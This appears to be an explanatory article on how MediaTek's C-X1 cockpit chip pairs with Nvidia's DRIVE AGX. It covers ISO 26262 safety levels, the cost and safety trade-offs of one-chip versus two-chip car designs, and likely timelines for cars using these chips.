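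In August 2026, Nvidia and MediaTek wrote only that Dimensity Auto "can work alongside" DRIVE AGX. MediaTek had explained in April 2025 that both computers run Nvidia's DriveOS operating system, so they can share resources and a carmaker has some freedom to choose which one runs an application. Together they can handle all of the car's functions.

MediaTek clearly describes two processors, although NVIDIA says on its website that DRIVE AGX is integrated "into" the Dimensity Auto platform, which makes them sound like one product.

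MediaTek has not published a list of what passes between them. The division of work implies an exchange like this:

| Direction | Data |
|---|---|
| DRIVE AGX to C-X1 | Positions of nearby cars, people and lane markings for the driver's display; warnings; requests for the driver to take over |
| C-X1 to DRIVE AGX | Destination and route; the driver's settings, such as following distance; whether the driver is paying attention |

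Most of this data takes little bandwidth. A list of 200 nearby objects at 100 bytes each, sent 30 times a second, comes to 0.6 megabytes a second. Uncompressed full-HD video from one camera takes about 124 megabytes a second at 30 frames a second, so it makes sense to send the list and draw the scene on the C-X1's GPU.

Sharing computing power is harder. When the car is parked, DRIVE AGX is mostly idle and could run the voice assistant's language model, but it would have to run the whole model. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 70 GB/s of memory bandwidth, while a 10-gigabit network connection, for example, carries at most 1.25 GB/s. DriveOS may make it easier to move a program between the two computers, but it can't combine them into one large processor.

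### Why driving functions need stricter certification

At 120 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 17 meters in half a second. The driver may not notice if the map freezes for that long, but if the driving computer freezes, the car covers those 17 meters without new steering or braking commands.

To score this difference under ISO 26262, engineers rate how badly a failure could injure people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 requires the strictest level, ASIL-D. Each point below 10 lowers the level by one, down to ASIL-A at 7. The ratings below are illustrative.

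| Failure | Injury | Frequency | Difficulty | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car steers sharply by itself | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL-D |
| The brake warning light stays dark | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL-B |

The second failure could also kill someone, but most drivers would feel that the brakes were weak and slow down. This is why ASIL-B can be enough for the C-X1's warning lights.

The levels have numerical targets for hardware. ASIL-D allows fewer than 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours of operation, compared with 100 for ASIL-B. For a million cars each driven 400 hours a year, that means fewer than 4 such failures a year under ASIL-D and fewer than 40 under ASIL-B.

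Chip designers meet the stricter target partly with lockstep cores. Two CPU cores run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their results. If the results differ, the chip detects an error and can switch to a safe state. The second core adds cost but no speed, so using lockstep for games and films would be wasteful.

Even with two computers, the driving system depends on the cockpit. When automated driving reaches its limits, the C-X1 may have to display the request to take over, and it monitors whether the driver is awake. If the cockpit computer crashes at that moment, DRIVE AGX has to slow the car down safely by itself, as if nobody were ready to drive.

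### Two computers or one

Qualcomm and others run the cockpit and driving functions on the same chip. By June 2026, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8775 was in mass production and the faster 8797 was close to large-scale use, according to Gasgoo. ResearchInChina lists the 8775 in the Buick Electra L7 and in a car from the Chinese brand Arcfox. Black Sesame, a Chinese chip company, also offers a single chip for the whole car, according to Gasgoo's *Black Sesame's Erite* (2026). Nvidia promoted Thor as a chip for both jobs when it introduced it in 2022, so pairing it with the C-X1 is not technically necessary.

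Cost is the best argument for using one chip. The car needs only one main circuit board, one cooling system and one pool of memory, and the functions can take turns using the same hardware. The Buick's chip can prioritize driving or the cockpit, balance the two, or switch between them over time. The Arcfox does both jobs with 144 TOPS, about a third of what MediaTek claims for the C-X1's cockpit functions alone, although the companies may count TOPS differently. These savings matter in China, where cars priced from 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $14,000 to $28,000) make up half of passenger-car sales.

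But the saving depends on how many buyers want advanced driver assistance. Suppose a cockpit computer costs $300, a driving computer $800 and a combined one $900. If every buyer wants driver assistance, the combined computer saves $200 per car. If only a quarter want it and the carmaker sells the driving computer as an option, separate computers cost an average of $500 per car, while the combined one still costs $900. At these prices, the combined computer is cheaper only if more than 75% of buyers want driver assistance. A carmaker could also put a smaller chip in the basic version, but it would then have to develop and test two designs.

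Two computers are better for safety, mainly because it is easier to prove that their functions don't interfere with each other. When functions with different ASILs share a chip, the carmaker has to show that the less critical software cannot disturb the driving software by taking its memory or delaying its calculations. Otherwise, it must develop all the software to the stricter standard. A single chip, however, needs no cable or connectors between two computers, which removes a possible source of failure and reduces the delay in passing data between functions.

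**Upgrades** are also easier with two computers. Cockpit technology changes quickly, and a carmaker can install a successor to the C-X1 while keeping a driving computer it has tested for years. With one chip, upgrading the graphics also means replacing the chip used for driving, so the carmaker has to repeat many of the safety tests. Software-only updates can be simpler with one computer because engineers have fewer combinations of versions to test.

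One chip therefore suits a high-volume model with the same modest driver assistance in every version, while two suit an expensive model with demanding automated driving, which is where MediaTek is trying to sell the C-X1. However, Leapmotor's D19 uses the combined design even though it is expensive. Qualcomm (2026) says this design reduces cost and simplifies development.

In December 2025, MediaTek announced that it and DENSO were also developing a chip for driver assistance and cockpits (MediaTek, 2025). *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets* (Peddie, 2026) reports that MediaTek contributed its own CPU, AI and image-processing technology, and that the design includes lockstep cores. If the chip succeeds, it could compete with the two-computer design that combines the C-X1 and DRIVE AGX.

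Nvidia has a stronger position with carmakers than MediaTek does. TechInsights' *Chinese OEMs Accelerate Shift Toward AI-Centric Vehicle Compute Platforms* (2026), based on relationships between 25 carmakers and 38 chip companies, identifies Nvidia, Qualcomm and Huawei as increasingly influential in future vehicle design. A carmaker that already uses DRIVE AGX has a reason to consider the C-X1 because its engineers know DriveOS.

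### From choosing a chip to selling the car

A cockpit chip usually goes through four stages on its way into a car:

1. **Selection.** The carmaker, or a supplier that builds its computers, compares chips and chooses one for a planned model.
2. **Adaptation.** Engineers design a computer around the chip and make the operating systems, displays and apps work on it.
3. **Validation.** They test the computer in heat, cold and vibration, then in prototype cars. The chip has to pass AEC-Q100, a set of reliability tests for car electronics, and the safety functions have to meet ISO 26262.
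4. **Production.** The factory builds trial cars, corrects faults and increases output. Only now does the chip company begin to sell large quantities.

These stages overlap. Evertiq's *Infineon, MediaTek to advance AI-driven in-cabin solutions* (2026) reported that MediaTek was still approving a memory part for the C-X1 two months after the Foxtron announcement.

Car programs take three to five years to produce revenue, according to Peddie, who gives no source for the figure. Chinese companies can be faster. For example, the start-up 新芯航途 was founded in December 2023, and SAIC Volkswagen opened presales of a car with the start-up's X7 driving chip 27 months later, in March 2026. Huanqiu (2026) reports that the two companies tested the chip together on city roads and in extreme conditions, and that it received AEC-Q100 and ISO 26262 certificates.

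At that pace, presales of a Foxtron car with the C-X1 would begin around September 2028. Peddie's range would put the car's arrival between mid-2029 and mid-2031, so the lack of a car in December 2026 is not a sign of failure. An earlier launch is possible, because the C-X1 already exists and Foxtron may have started work on it before June 2026.

The future platforms promised in August will probably take longer to arrive. MediaTek presented the C-X1 as ready for carmakers 23 months after its 2023 agreement with Nvidia. If the companies began a successor in August 2026 and worked at the same speed, it would be ready in July 2028. Cars using it would follow between 2031 and 2033 if carmakers waited for the finished chip, but could arrive a year or more earlier if carmakers chose it during development.

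MediaTek's work with DENSO shows that a project can also stall late in development. On December 3, 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that the project had stalled because Toyota, its expected main customer, had not committed to buying the chip. Kothari writes in *Toyota Could Walk Away From A Self-Driving Chip* that the companies had by then spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that the chip was on track for mass production at TSMC. Toyota has not made a final decision. Peddie thinks MediaTek could offer the design to another carmaker, but expects the setback to delay its driver-assistance revenue until near the end of the decade.
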